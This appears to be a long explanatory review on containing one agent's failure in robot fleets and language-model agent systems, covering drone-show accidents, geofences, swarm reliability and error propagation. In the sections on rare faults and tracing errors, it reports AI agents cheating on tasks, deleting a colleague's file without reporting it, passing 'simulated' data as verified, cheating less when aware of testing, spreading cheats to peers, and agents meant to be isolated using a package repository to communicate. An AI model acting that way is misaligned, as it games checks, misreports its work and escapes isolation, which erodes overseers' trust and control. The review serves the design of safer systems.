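# Containing the failure of one agent in a fleet of robots or AI software agents

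## Fleets, failures and what containment means

A fleet is a group of robots or software agents that work on shared or linked tasks. A software agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls and messages, to carry out a task. When one member of a fleet breaks, errs or falls under an attacker's control, it can harm the other members and the world outside. Containment means keeping that harm within a stated boundary. Roboticists have worked on this problem for decades, but the literature on software agents is only a few years old, and part of it borrows from robotics and control theory. Whether the borrowed guarantees still hold depends largely on a few physical facts that are true of robots but mostly not of programs.

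A drone light show is one of the simplest kinds of robot fleet. On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 small quadcopters over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. Each followed its own list of timed waypoints, at times only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so safety depended on each one being in the right place at the right second. Within minutes, 427 were in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

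In software, an orchestrator agent might split a large programming job into subtasks and start a worker agent for each. The workers run in parallel, edit the same files and keep notes in a shared memory. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement in commercial coding tools, but little deliberate coordination between agents elsewhere in the firms they consulted for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Australian research body Gradient Institute. They count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, so two workers that never exchange a message are linked if both can open the same file.

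### How an agent fails

In a complete failure, the agent stops working. A drone's motors cut out and it drops, or a worker agent crashes and leaves the orchestrator waiting for a reply. This is usually the easiest failure to notice, and engineers sometimes cause it on purpose. For example, the Melbourne drones had a geofence, a boundary that triggers an automatic response. A drone that crossed it turned back, and if it stayed outside, its motors shut down.

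An agent that partially fails loses some of its functions but still influences the other agents. Fifteen seconds after take-off, the Melbourne ground station showed errors for 45 drones, and for another 78 over the next half minute. These drones were still flying, but in the wrong place, and some hit their neighbours. In a swarm experiment described in the next section, partially failed robots held the others back more than completely failed ones did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented software case. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" off a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The forecasting agent does nearly everything else well, which is partly why nothing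 downstream catches the error.

A Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing, may behave in any way, including sending different falsehoods to different peers. A robot might report one position to the neighbour on its left and another to the neighbour on its right. Byzantine behaviour also includes stopping and half-working, so a defence that survives Byzantine agents survives these milder failures too, provided few enough agents fail. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested language-model agents that had no stake in the outcome and exchanged proposals until they settled on one number. A single Byzantine agent was enough to collapse their success rate. This result calls for some caution, because even without a Byzantine agent, larger groups agreed more slowly and less reliably than smaller ones. Those tests used groups of 4 to 16 agents on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The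 classical guarantees for this problem assume deterministic algorithms, and language models are not deterministic algorithms, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts a consensus rule from that tradition to language-model agents.

In a common-cause failure, several agents fail together because they share a model, an input, a service or a condition. In Melbourne the shared condition was wind, which over the harbour reached more than twice the drones' published limit of 8 metres per second. ATSB is still investigating a similar loss, in which 89 drones went down during a display at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, and which may have had a different cause. For software, the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues imagines five fraud-detection agents, all tuned from one base model, that miss the same new scheme and so report high confidence that nothing is wrong. The 2026 report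 by Reid and colleagues cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Most containment techniques put a boundary around one agent and rely on the others being healthy. If the others share the same flaw, the whole fleet can fail even if every boundary holds.

### Accident or attack

ATSB's investigators also considered whether someone had spoofed the drones by feeding their satellite receivers a false signal. They ruled this out because the positions on the ground station's screen matched security-camera footage.

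The cause of a failure often does not change the response. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults among software agents, treats out-of-date data, garbled tool output and prompt injection (text planted where a model will read it as an instruction) in the same way. In each case an agent has produced faulty output, and finding out which other agents have already used it is more urgent than working out who is to blame. A containment design that has to diagnose the cause first will generally act later than one that does not.

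This indifference to cause has limits. A geofence responds when wind pushes a drone across it, but a spoofed drone may compute that it is still inside, so the geofence fails to contain it. Zhan and colleagues assume that faulty agents do not adapt to evade the controls, and that the components enforcing those controls remain trustworthy. An attacker can violate either assumption. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, include an adversary who controls the coordinator or the defences. Attackers also choose their targets. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of resilient multi-robot systems, note that well-designed complex networks tolerate random component failures but are remarkably fragile to targeted attacks. A design can therefore ignore the cause of a failure when responding to it, but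 its designers must consider the cause when they estimate how likely the worst case is.

### Safe agents in an unsafe collection

Everything so far has been about an agent going wrong, but a fleet can also fail when every agent is working properly. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," and another of their invented cases shows how such a failure can happen.

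One agent at a retail company must keep products in stock, and another must keep cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of buffer, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents hit their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between too little stock and too much. A test of either agent alone could easily miss this problem because it arises from their interaction.

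Reid and colleagues argue in their 2026 report that failures of a multi-agent system cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so whoever approves a deployment has to examine the whole system. It seems hard to dispute that such failures can happen, since one coherent example is enough to show it, but how often they happen is a separate question. The report cites an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Yang and colleagues are more cautious. They note that a failure observed in a multi-agent system may be a single-agent failure that would have happened anyway, and they suggest removing the link between the agents to see whether the failure persists. They add that interaction does not always make a system less secure. For example, several agents voting can correct one agent's error if their errors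 are independent.

This complicates containment, because there may be no faulty agent to isolate. In the retail case, the sensible place to intervene is the ordering process that both agents share.

### Boundaries, blast radius and the price of containment

Whether a failure counts as contained depends on where the boundary lies, so a claim of containment means little unless somebody named the boundary beforehand. On 16 July 2021 three robots collided on the storage grid of an Ocado grocery warehouse in Erith, on the edge of London, and started a fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), the damage was limited to less than 1% of the grid, so containment worked if the boundary was that patch of grid. It looks rather worse for the building as a whole. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that about 800 staff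 evacuated and that around 100 firefighters attended the deep-seated fire, which they had under control only at 02:17 the next morning. The warehouse resumed work on 18 July, but ten days after the fire Ocado was still working to restore normal service.

The blast radius of a failure is everything it can reach before it stops or something stops it. For the Melbourne drones, the operator had calculated how wide a spectator-free exclusion zone had to be beyond the geofence to contain a drone that left at maximum speed with a tailwind at the wind limit. At a height of 400 feet (122 metres), the zone had to be 70 metres wide, but the pilot set the geofence by hand and left 47 to 54 metres. The method was sound enough, but the result depended on the assumed wind speed. When ATSB repeated the calculation for twice the permitted wind, at the show's planned maximum height of 126 metres, the required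 width was more than 100 metres.

A containment design trades off the harm that gets through, the healthy work that is lost, and the time the design needs to act. Zhan and colleagues measured all three on a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp on or off. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and did not use the schedule. The alert came either before the assistant read the corrupted entry or 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users.

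With the late alert and no containment, 13 faulty lamp commands per run went through. Rejecting the planner's output after the alert still let 13 through, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the planner's whole team reduced the number to zero but also stopped the assistant. Blocking every device command also reduced it to zero, but stopped all the work of the automation agent, which was not at fault. Airlock's quarantine, which pauses only what the bad entry has reached, let no faulty lamp commands through and preserved all 10 of the automation agent's commands, but the assistant gave no correct answers.

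The early alert reverses part of the ranking. With it, simply rejecting the planner's output stopped every faulty command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, while the quarantine kept 9 correct. These are averages over five runs on a testbed that Airlock's designers built, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. But the reversal seems likely to generalise, because a crude control is often good enough when it acts before anyone has used the faulty output.

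There was little time to act in this experiment, because the first preventable lamp command typically arrived 7.6 seconds after the late alert, and an order to the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds to have effect. In Melbourne, the pilot successfully commanded the drones to hold position about a minute after the first error messages. A first attempt had failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to send the command to. More than half the fleet was showing errors when the command succeeded.

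Containment can hinder a fleet's work even when nothing fails. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions between agents could also impair the agents' collaboration. This is to be expected, because faults spread through the same channels that agents use to work together.

### What robot methods take for granted

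Robot containment methods lean on four physical facts, and the techniques in later sections stand or fall by them.

| Physical fact | What it allows | Nearest equivalent for software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors can measure position | Checking the distance to a boundary or a neighbour | Exact logs of calls and messages, but no measure of distance to harm |
| Motion obeys known equations | Predicting where a command leads | No general model; statistics from past logs |
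| Speed and acceleration have limits | Bounding how far a fault gets in a given time | None by nature; quotas and time limits can impose one |
| Influence mostly needs proximity | Ignoring robots that are far away | None by nature; permissions can restrict who reaches whom |

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use all four at once in a method that keeps robots from colliding. Suppose two robots approach head-on at their top speeds, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and can brake at $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The distance they need to stop is

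$$\frac{(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2}{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)}.$$

In one of their simulations, every robot has a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. Nimble robots can brake at 1.2 metres per second squared and sluggish ones at 0.6. For one of each, the stopping distance is 1.44 / 3.6, or 0.4 metres. The radius beyond which a robot can safely ignore the other is this distance plus the gap that must always remain between them and a margin that depends on how cautiously the designer tunes the method. Each robot in a fleet of thousands therefore needs to check only a few neighbours.

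Software has nothing quite like this radius. The first difference is position. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which applies control theory to language-model agents, separates the true state of the world, such as the money in a customer's account, from the text that an agent observes, such as the HTML of a shop's web page. A monitor can log every action an agent takes, arguably with more precision than the Melbourne drones' satellite positioning, which was accurate to centimetres. But the log contains no measure of how close the agent is to a limit, equivalent to a drone being two metres from the fence.

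The method of Wang and colleagues takes whatever command a robot's controller proposes and corrects it if necessary. It needs a model of how the robot's body responds to a command, but it doesn't need an understandable controller. The controller could therefore be a language model, which the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes as a black box "lacking a theory of assured control". The missing equations are those that would describe how the software around an agent responds to its actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that barrier-function filters start from a model of those dynamics, while only logs of state, action and outcome are available for agents. Such a model is even harder to build for a fleet, because the surroundings of one agent include the other agents, and the effect of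 a message depends on how another language model responds to it.

Speed limits are easier to impose artificially. Reid and colleagues observe in their 2026 report that a failure among agents can cascade faster than a human can intervene. Designers can set quotas and deadlines, and Airlock's runtime ends tasks that exceed theirs. However, these limits only count actions or seconds. Unlike a drone, which cannot cross the harbour in a single step, a software agent may delete a database with one permitted command.

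Even among robots, distance does not always contain a failure, since the Melbourne drones shared the same wind and the same ground station. Among software agents, distance is hardly a constraint at all. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes how agents' messages get forwarded, summarised, amplified and stored in shared memory, so that a local failure may become a system-wide one. Storage has no good physical analogue, because a bad note in shared memory can mislead an agent that starts work next week, whereas a robot that has driven away can no longer hit anything in the area it left. Permissions are the best substitute for distance, and could be better in one respect, because a designer can set them at will. But they separate agents only if the designer has thought of every channel. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as Zhan and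 colleagues summarise it, agents meant to be isolated from one another used a software package repository as a message board.

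## Estimating how far one agent's failure spreads

A designer deciding where to put a boundary needs some idea of how far a failure would spread without one. Engineers often start with failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list every way a component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole system. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) applies this method to a swarm of small wheeled robots that must find a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The robots keep together by radio, and one that starts to lose contact with its neighbours turns back.

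One study of a robot swarm listed six failures and checked each against five things the swarm had to do: stay together, keep its radio network connected, move towards a beacon, avoid obstacles and surround the beacon.

| What fails in one robot | Effect on the swarm | Tasks seriously affected, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | The robot stands still but keeps its radio links, and holds the others back | 3 |
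| Radio | The robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle | 0 |
| Collision sensors | The robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon | 0 |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none | 0 |
| Control software | At worst, the same as motor failure | 3 |
| Everything | The robot becomes a fixed obstacle | 0 |

Only 6 of the 30 combinations were serious, and all six were caused by a robot that stayed still while its radio kept working. When a robot loses all power, its own work stops, but the others drive around it.

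This kind of analysis depends on how completely engineers list the hazards. Winfield and Nembrini admit that there is no formal method for finding them, so engineers brainstorm. They considered only faults inside the robots, so their table would not have included wind of the kind that brought down the Melbourne drones. They also assumed that only a few robots, under about 5% of the swarm, had failed at the same time. The table also doesn't show how long a swarm stays stuck.

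### Ten robots and an anchor

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured this with ten e-pucks, which are small desktop robots. Each robot steered away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without needing to, it turned towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from its neighbours' infrared flashes. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. No single robot could sense the beacon's direction, and the method needed at least five robots.

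The experimenters then made one or two robots fail, either completely or only in the motors, and timed how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times. The baseline is the time the swarm would take to get clear of a failed robot if the failure did not slow the swarm.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 | 174 |
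| One robot dead | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots dead | 453 | 172 |
| One robot, motors only | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the normal variation between runs. One robot with dead motors delayed it by about nine minutes. The figure for two robots with dead motors probably understates the harm, because the average leaves out runs in which the swarm never gets free.

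The infrared flashes explain the difference. A robot without power stops flashing, so its neighbours treat it as an obstacle and go round it. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing, so its neighbours still count it when judging where the swarm's centre is, and they keep turning back towards that centre. The swarm escapes only when its attraction to the beacon is stronger than this pull. Sometimes a healthy robot stays behind, circling the broken one.

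### How many robots the group can lose

There is a simple argument that large groups are safe. If each robot fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ fail with probability $p^N$, which soon becomes tiny as $N$ grows. But this argument assumes that one surviving robot can do the job, and a lone e-puck cannot. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore use a *k*-out-of-*N* model, in which the group works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ robots do:

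$$P(k,N,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{N-i},\qquad r=e^{-t/T}$$

Here $T$ is the mean time before a robot fails and $r$ is the probability that a given robot still works at time $t$. Each term of the sum is the probability that exactly $i$ robots work. The value used for $T$, 480 minutes, comes from another team's two-year record of 13 robots from three manufacturers, because nobody had systematic data on e-pucks.

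After 100 minutes, $r$ is $e^{-100/480}$, or 0.81. If at least five of the ten robots must work, the reliability is about 0.995 at 100 minutes, 0.92 at 200 and 0.71 at 300. If at least nine must work, the sum has only two terms. At 100 minutes these are 0.29 for exactly nine working robots and 0.12 for all ten, so the reliability is 0.41.

Both calculations use the same robots, so the estimate depends on choosing the right value of $k$. Five would be right if failed robots vanished. In the trials, however, they could hold back the rest of the swarm. The swarm always escaped one robot with dead motors, but two such robots stopped it permanently in four runs out of ten, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore set $k$ at 90% of $N$. The number of failures the group can survive depends on how the robots fail.

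They went on to ask whether a larger swarm would be safer. A failure can occur anywhere in the swarm, so on average the swarm has to travel half its own diameter to leave the failed robot behind. The diameter grows with the square root of $N$. The speed falls with the square root of $N$, because larger swarms of this type move more slowly. With $D$ and $C$ as constants for density and speed, the time to get clear is

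$$t_s=\frac{D\sqrt{N}}{2C/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{D}{2C}\,N,$$

so it grows in proportion to the number of robots. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

A swarm of 40 would therefore need about 59 minutes to get away from one robot with failed motors. In that time each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, so 4.6 of the 40 fail on average, while the 90% rule allows only four. The swarm's reliability is about 0.5, compared with roughly 0.9 for a swarm of 20. But when Bjerknes and Winfield tripled the mean time before failure to 24 hours, the swarm could grow to 70 robots before its reliability fell to 0.9.

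The number 40 is a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from one task and ten robots, and the 87.9 seconds comes from a single swarm size. The calculation also treats every failure as the worst kind, although the 480 minutes covers failures of all kinds. Bjerknes and Winfield accept that the true figures may be higher or lower. They were challenging the common assumption that swarms are robust by default, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. More generally, a group is at risk when new failures arrive faster than it can get away from old ones. As this swarm grew, failures became more frequent and getting away from them took longer.

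The argument applies to team work, where the result depends on interaction. It is much weaker for parallel work, where any one robot could finish the task alone and the others only speed it up. The distinction also fits software quite well. A hundred agents that answer separate customer emails work in parallel, whereas an orchestrator and workers that build on each other's code are a team.

### Tracing errors between software agents

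A failure modes and effects analysis of software agents can show, as with the robots, that a partial failure does more damage than a complete one. The forecasting agent in the invented factory case did more damage by misreading its chart than it would have by crashing. After a crash, the purchasing agent would have received no number, and somebody would probably have noticed.

Listing the failure modes is much harder for a language model than for a wheeled robot with motors, sensors, a radio and a battery, because the model can be wrong about anything it can write about. An alternative is to work backwards from failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 95 runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections of question-answering and programming tasks. For each run, a separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read the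 whole log and recorded where the error began, where agents reused it, where it surfaced and whether anything in the log contradicted it before then.

Errors made a median of five hops between their origin and the visible failure, with a range of two to eight. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and somebody then acted on it. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and about two-thirds of the run passed before it surfaced. Misread observations travelled a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabricated facts.

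In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", then passed the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Rolling an agent back to just before its error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task brief or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

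Wang and colleagues also found a failure that a list of agents' faults would not include. In 26 of the larger collection's 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

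Every run in the sample had failed, so these numbers describe only errors that got through, and the median of five hops doesn't measure how many errors agents catch after one hop. No human checked Claude's records directly, but in 59% of the 88 runs, the origin it chose was within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked. That is decent agreement, given that the decisive mistake can come later than the origin. A more serious gap is that agents rarely touched a shared or outside system in these runs, so the runs provide no evidence of how far an error spreads beyond the agents themselves.

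### Predicting spread from local measurements

Tracing works only after a failure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the spread with a model they call REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They ran a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error, such as a wrong date. A separate language model scored, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. It scored four kinds of error separately, including factual errors and hallucinations.

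From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues fitted two matrices for each agent. One describes how differences in the messages an agent receives combine into a difference in its total input. The other describes how much of that input difference appears in its output, which is small for an agent that tends to correct errors and large for one that repeats them. REPA then chains these local measurements along the workflow:

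$$\hat{y}=C\,(I+W+W^2+\dots+W^L)\,M\,B\,z$$

Here $z$ is the planted difference, and $B$ feeds it to the agents that see it directly. $M$ turns differences in input into differences in output, and each further factor of $W$ carries the result across one more link. $L$ is the number of links in the longest chain, and $C$ picks out the final answer. With only one kind of error, we multiply the fractions passed on along each route and add the results across routes. If three agents in a row pass on 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of the difference that reaches them, 0.36 of it arrives at the end. If a second route delivers another 0.2, the total is 0.56.

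REPA was much better at ranking experimental conditions by how far the error spread than at predicting the amount of spread. Yu and colleagues compared predicted with measured spread on each of three Qwen models, and the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The best simpler method, a regression straight from the planted error to the final output, reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA's average error in predicting the amount was 0.22 to 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test over ten subject areas, its rank correlation for questions about photosynthesis was 0.82, but its average error was 0.39. A designer could reasonably use REPA to decide which agent to check first, but not to guarantee that the damage will stay below some limit.

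In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues planted a factual error in material that every agent received, and accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across six workflows. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, so most local errors did not reach the final answer. This fits with the long chains in the 95 failed runs, because those are the runs in which nothing stopped the error. The losses also varied with how the team was arranged.

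REPA has two limits that matter for a real fleet. First, Yu and colleagues tested it on six fixed workflows, but an orchestrator that starts new workers as it runs has no fixed chain to multiply along. Second, in the main prediction tests, the scoring model received information about the planted error with an instruction to ignore it, so its scores were not fully blind.

### Rare faults in large fleets

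The chance that at least one agent fails rises with the size of the fleet. If each agent fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none of $N$ agents fails is $(1-p)^N$. Winfield and Nembrini used this expression in 2005 for a swarm that a single robot with failed motors could stop. They combined it with the chance that every robot has failed. With failure probabilities of 0.1% for the motors and 10% for the whole robot, the most reliable swarm had only three or four members. They cautioned readers about this result, but it shows how quickly the risk of one harmful member can outweigh the benefit of spares.

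For software agents, one source of a failure rate is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task, for instance to pass an automated check. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating can harm work outside the agent's own task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

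OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. For 100 independent agents that each do one run, the chance of at least one cheat is

$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 0.55.$$

The probability passes one half at 87 agents, or at nine agents if the rate is the 8.0% that Gray Swan measured for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It depends on the total number of runs, so it is the same for ten agents with ten tasks each as for 100 agents with one task each.

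This calculation assumes that the rate measured in a test is also the rate in real use, which is doubtful for several reasons. An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also have a rate of 0.8%. A fleet running that model would almost certainly contain a cheat if it met only that scenario, and would contain none if it never met it. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. Across that interval, the chance that at least one of 100 agents cheats ranges from 70% to near certainty.

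Models may also behave differently when they know they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post also reports that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on another benchmark, roughly seven times Gray Swan's figure. The choice of scenarios evidently matters a lot, so 0.8% is best read as the rate on Gray Swan's scenarios only.

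The other weak point is the assumption that agents cheat independently. In the extreme case, 100 copies of one model given the same task would always behave alike. The expected number of cheats would still be 0.8, but the chance of at least one would fall from 55% to 0.8%, and if one agent cheated, all 100 would.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

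Vaid's agents were unusually ready to cheat. In one experiment, Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Cheating rates may therefore be much lower elsewhere, but the effect of exposure is harder to dismiss because Vaid varied only what the agents saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. For a fleet whose members read each other's work, the 55% is therefore at best an estimate of the chance that cheating starts, and how many agents end up cheating depends on how many see the first cheat.

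## Limiting where agents can go and what they can touch

How far a fault spreads depends partly on what the faulty agent can reach, and a designer can restrict that before anything goes wrong. Drone operators do this with geofences. For software agents, the closest equivalents are isolated environments, lists of permitted network addresses, budgets, and permissions that expire. None of these controls depends on detecting that an agent is faulty, so they can also contain faults that nobody predicted.

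### How a geofence works

Before the flight, the operator draws zones as polygons on a map, usually with a minimum and maximum height. The vehicle must stay inside a keep-in zone and outside every keep-out zone, such as the airspace above a building. During the flight, the geofence repeatedly estimates the vehicle's position, compares it with the polygons, predicts whether the vehicle is about to cross an edge, and responds if it is.

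A program can check whether a vehicle is inside a polygonal fence by ray casting. It draws a straight line from the vehicle to a distant point and counts the polygon edges that the line crosses. If the number is odd, the vehicle is inside. Predicting whether the vehicle will cross the fence also requires its speed and some allowance for errors in the estimates. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues build this prediction into the vehicle's controller by limiting how fast the vehicle may approach the fence, an idea close to the control barrier functions in the next section.

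The mildest response is to hover. The vehicle can also return to its launch point, land where it is, or cut power to its motors and fall. Of these, only cutting the power works when the flight controls have failed, so it is the usual last resort, although it may destroy the vehicle and hurt anyone underneath.

Any of these responses has to start well before the boundary. Suppose a drone flies straight at the fence at a speed $v$ of 15 m/s. The system takes a time $t$ of 1 second to react, the drone brakes at a rate $a$ of 5 m/s², and the position estimate can be wrong by a distance $e$ of 3 metres. The response must then start at a distance of

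$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+e = 15+22.5+3 = 40.5\ \text{metres}$$

from the boundary. In a field 100 metres wide, buffers of this size on both sides leave a strip only 19 metres across. Halving the speed reduces the buffer to about 16 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A tailwind has the opposite effect. If it halves the drone's braking, the buffer grows to 63 metres, and it does so for every drone flying in that wind.

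### A fence that does not depend on the autopilot

Most commercial geofences are software that runs alongside the autopilot and shares its sensors, processor and operating system. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues warn in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that such a fence fails whenever the autopilot does, which is when the drone needs it. They cite an August 2010 test in which an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands and flew into protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

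NASA's Safeguard is a prototype geofence in a separate box with its own processor and positioning. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe it as a very simple system that constrains a more complex one. Autopilots are difficult and expensive to certify, but the geofence is small enough that the researchers could specify and verify its boundary calculations with formal methods.

Safeguard continually calculates how far the drone would travel if its motors lost power. It places a "terminate" boundary at that distance inside the real limit, and a warning boundary further in. Both boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone round. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard uses a separate line to end the flight, for example by releasing a parachute or cutting the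 power.

In one test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a road junction that Young and colleagues had marked as a keep-out zone. It backed away three times when warned. They then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warning and kept going, and the Safeguard geofence made it land before it reached the zone. Landing spared the drone but required working flight controls, so this didn't fully test the fence's independence from the drone's own systems.

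Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, went further and let Safeguard cut the motor power of two drones in flight. One drone was deliberately flown towards the boundary at 4.9 m/s from a height of about 30 metres. After the cut it travelled another 15 metres in 3 seconds and fell into a net. The other flight is more convincing because nobody had staged the fault. When the operator switched to automatic control, the drone surged upwards, began an emergency descent and drifted with the wind towards the boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

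The two drones travelled 3.1 and 6.1 metres further than a simple calculation for a falling object predicts. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still spinning down. Two falls in light winds are not enough to determine how large the margin should be.

Safeguard also cuts the power if either of its two GPS sources fails, or if they disagree too much. This is sensible for one drone over an empty field, but a loss of satellite signals could bring down every drone in a fleet at once. The two GPS sources also rely on the same satellites, so one false signal might mislead both. Young and colleagues reduced this risk by using a network of ground-based radio transmitters as an alternative source of position.

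### What the fences did at two drone shows

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 drones in light wind over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7°. Drones collided as they moved into their first formation, and many fell. One flew towards the audience, and a drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

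The rotation also put the fence too close to the audience. A 7° rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Somebody had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further. The preliminary report doesn't record whether the fence stopped any drone, but a fence in the wrong place can work as designed and still let a drone reach the crowd. The same error affects every drone that uses the fence. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, later suspended a pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show.

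In Melbourne in 2023, the drones' shared problem was the wind. The ATSB found that at least 11 drones crossed the geofence, but could not establish whether any left the wider exclusion zone that protected spectators. The geofence's first response was to send a drone back, which required the drone to make headway against the wind, and many could not even hold their position. When the pilot ordered the fleet to hover, most of the drones lacked the power to do so and sank into the harbour. Ordering the whole fleet home would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other.

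The fence also could not have made this site safe under the operator's own rules, which required 70 metres of clearance for a show at that height. The pilot measured only 62 metres between the edge of the show and a public jetty, so even a fence drawn exactly along that edge would have been too close. To meet the rules, the operator had to lower, shrink, move or cancel the show before take-off.

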